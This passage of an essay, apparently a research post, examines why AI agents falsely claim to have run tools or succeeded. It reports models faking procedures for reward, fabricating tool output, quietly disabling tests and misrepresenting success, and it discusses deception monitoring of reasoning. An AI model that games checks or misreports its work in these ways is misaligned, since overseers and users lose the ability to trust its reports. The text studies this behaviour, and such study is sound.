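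The missing images illustrate how a habit might arise. According to OpenAI's system card for o3, the model could crop and transform images while it reasoned. A model that has had a lot of practice answering questions about images might keep answering them the same way when no image is there. An observer who saw only the answer could easily conclude that the model believed it had seen an image.

False reports can also arise from the way training assigns rewards. In a blog post, Halstead and Westover discuss a user who asks a model to follow a procedure, such as trying every possible factor of a number. The program that scores the answer has no access to the model's reasoning, so a model that skips the procedure but claims to have followed it may score higher than one that admits the shortcut. The false claim helps only if the answer matches what the procedure would have given, because a confident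 wrong answer is penalized more. In a small test, o3-mini made more of these false claims when a comment in the task stated that the number was prime. This fits the argument, because the comment revealed the procedure's result.

Developers who can read a model's reasoning have more evidence than its answer alone. OpenAI used another model to look for deception in the reasoning behind a representative sample of conversations, and that model flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. These figures combine several kinds of deception, so they don't show how often a model noted an error and then claimed success. Counting those cases separately would help distinguish knowingly false reports from those caused by habit or false belief. If the reasoning doesn't mention the error, the report could still come from either habit or false belief.

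Similar behaviour occurs in real use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them, for example by falsely claiming that a review agent had approved their work. The study also describes agents that quietly disabled tests after reasoning that they shouldn't.

Users have also reported Claude Opus 4.8 describing tool output that never existed, sometimes after the software had cancelled part of a group of calls. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects these user reports, so it shows that the problem occurred but not how often. Filling in the missing output would be consistent with a habit of continuing with whatever normally follows a call.

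A real tool call can also mislead an observer. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking repeats the GPT-5 deception tests and adds one for a behaviour of GPT-5.1 Thinking, which used a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. An observer who assumed the model needed to calculate something would misread the call.

Many tests would miss a false claim made after a correct tool call. *ToolHACE* (2026) points out that tool benchmarks usually check the call and ignore the reply the model writes afterwards. Its dataset marks errors in the reply and includes a category for missing tools.

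### Whether to call it a belief

One objection to the first reading is that a language model has no beliefs. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that the basic function of a language model is to produce likely continuations of text, and that a simple question-answering system built on one does not properly have beliefs because it doesn't share the world in which people check whether claims are true. On this view, the model writes "I ran the script" only because that sentence is likely to follow a request to run a script.

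This argument applies less clearly to agents. When an agent calls a tool, the result or error message comes from outside the model and can change what the agent does next. If an agent responded to an error by lowering its forecast of success, trying another tool and turning down bets on the broken one, it would be acting as if its belief had changed. "Belief" could then be a useful name for whatever produces this pattern, without implying that the agent is conscious. The name would be less useful if the agent's forecasts, tool calls and reports each suggested a different belief.

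Correlations between forecasts and choices can't show that one causes the other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach, giving a model opposed beliefs to measure whether it seeks rewards. To adapt this to tools, researchers could train one copy of a model on documents that describe it as able to run code and another on documents that describe it as unable to, then give both the same tool list. If the first copy more often claimed to run scripts and also accepted more bets on succeeding, that would support the false-belief reading. If only its claims changed, the documents might merely have taught it what to say.

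Differences inside the model are harder to interpret. Yin and colleagues could distinguish correct replies from invented tool use by the model's internal activity, with about 64% accuracy in its later layers, compared with 50% for guessing. The two kinds of reply therefore differ internally, but the difference could lie in how the model produces the words rather than in whether it represents the tool as available.

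Making models honest could help identify false reports, since an agent that only pretended to have run a script should then stop claiming that it did. Anthropic has tested methods for doing this on models that make statements they believe to be false. The best results came from training on general examples that discourage deception and from prompts that encourage honesty. But an agent that falsely believes it ran the script would sincerely keep making the claim. Honesty training might also break a habit of inventing results.

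*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that many leading models lied when pressured to. Mythos Preview has since scored 95.4% for honesty on this benchmark. But a high honesty score doesn't show that an agent estimates its own ability correctly.

An experimenter could separate the three readings of the script example by running the same request in three fresh conversations. In the first, the experimenter would state in the tool list that the agent can't run code. In the second, the agent would choose between running the script for a reward and handing it to a person for a smaller but certain reward. In the third, the agent would have a code tool that returned an error. An agent that planned with a false belief would choose to run the script itself in the second conversation but change its plan in the other two.
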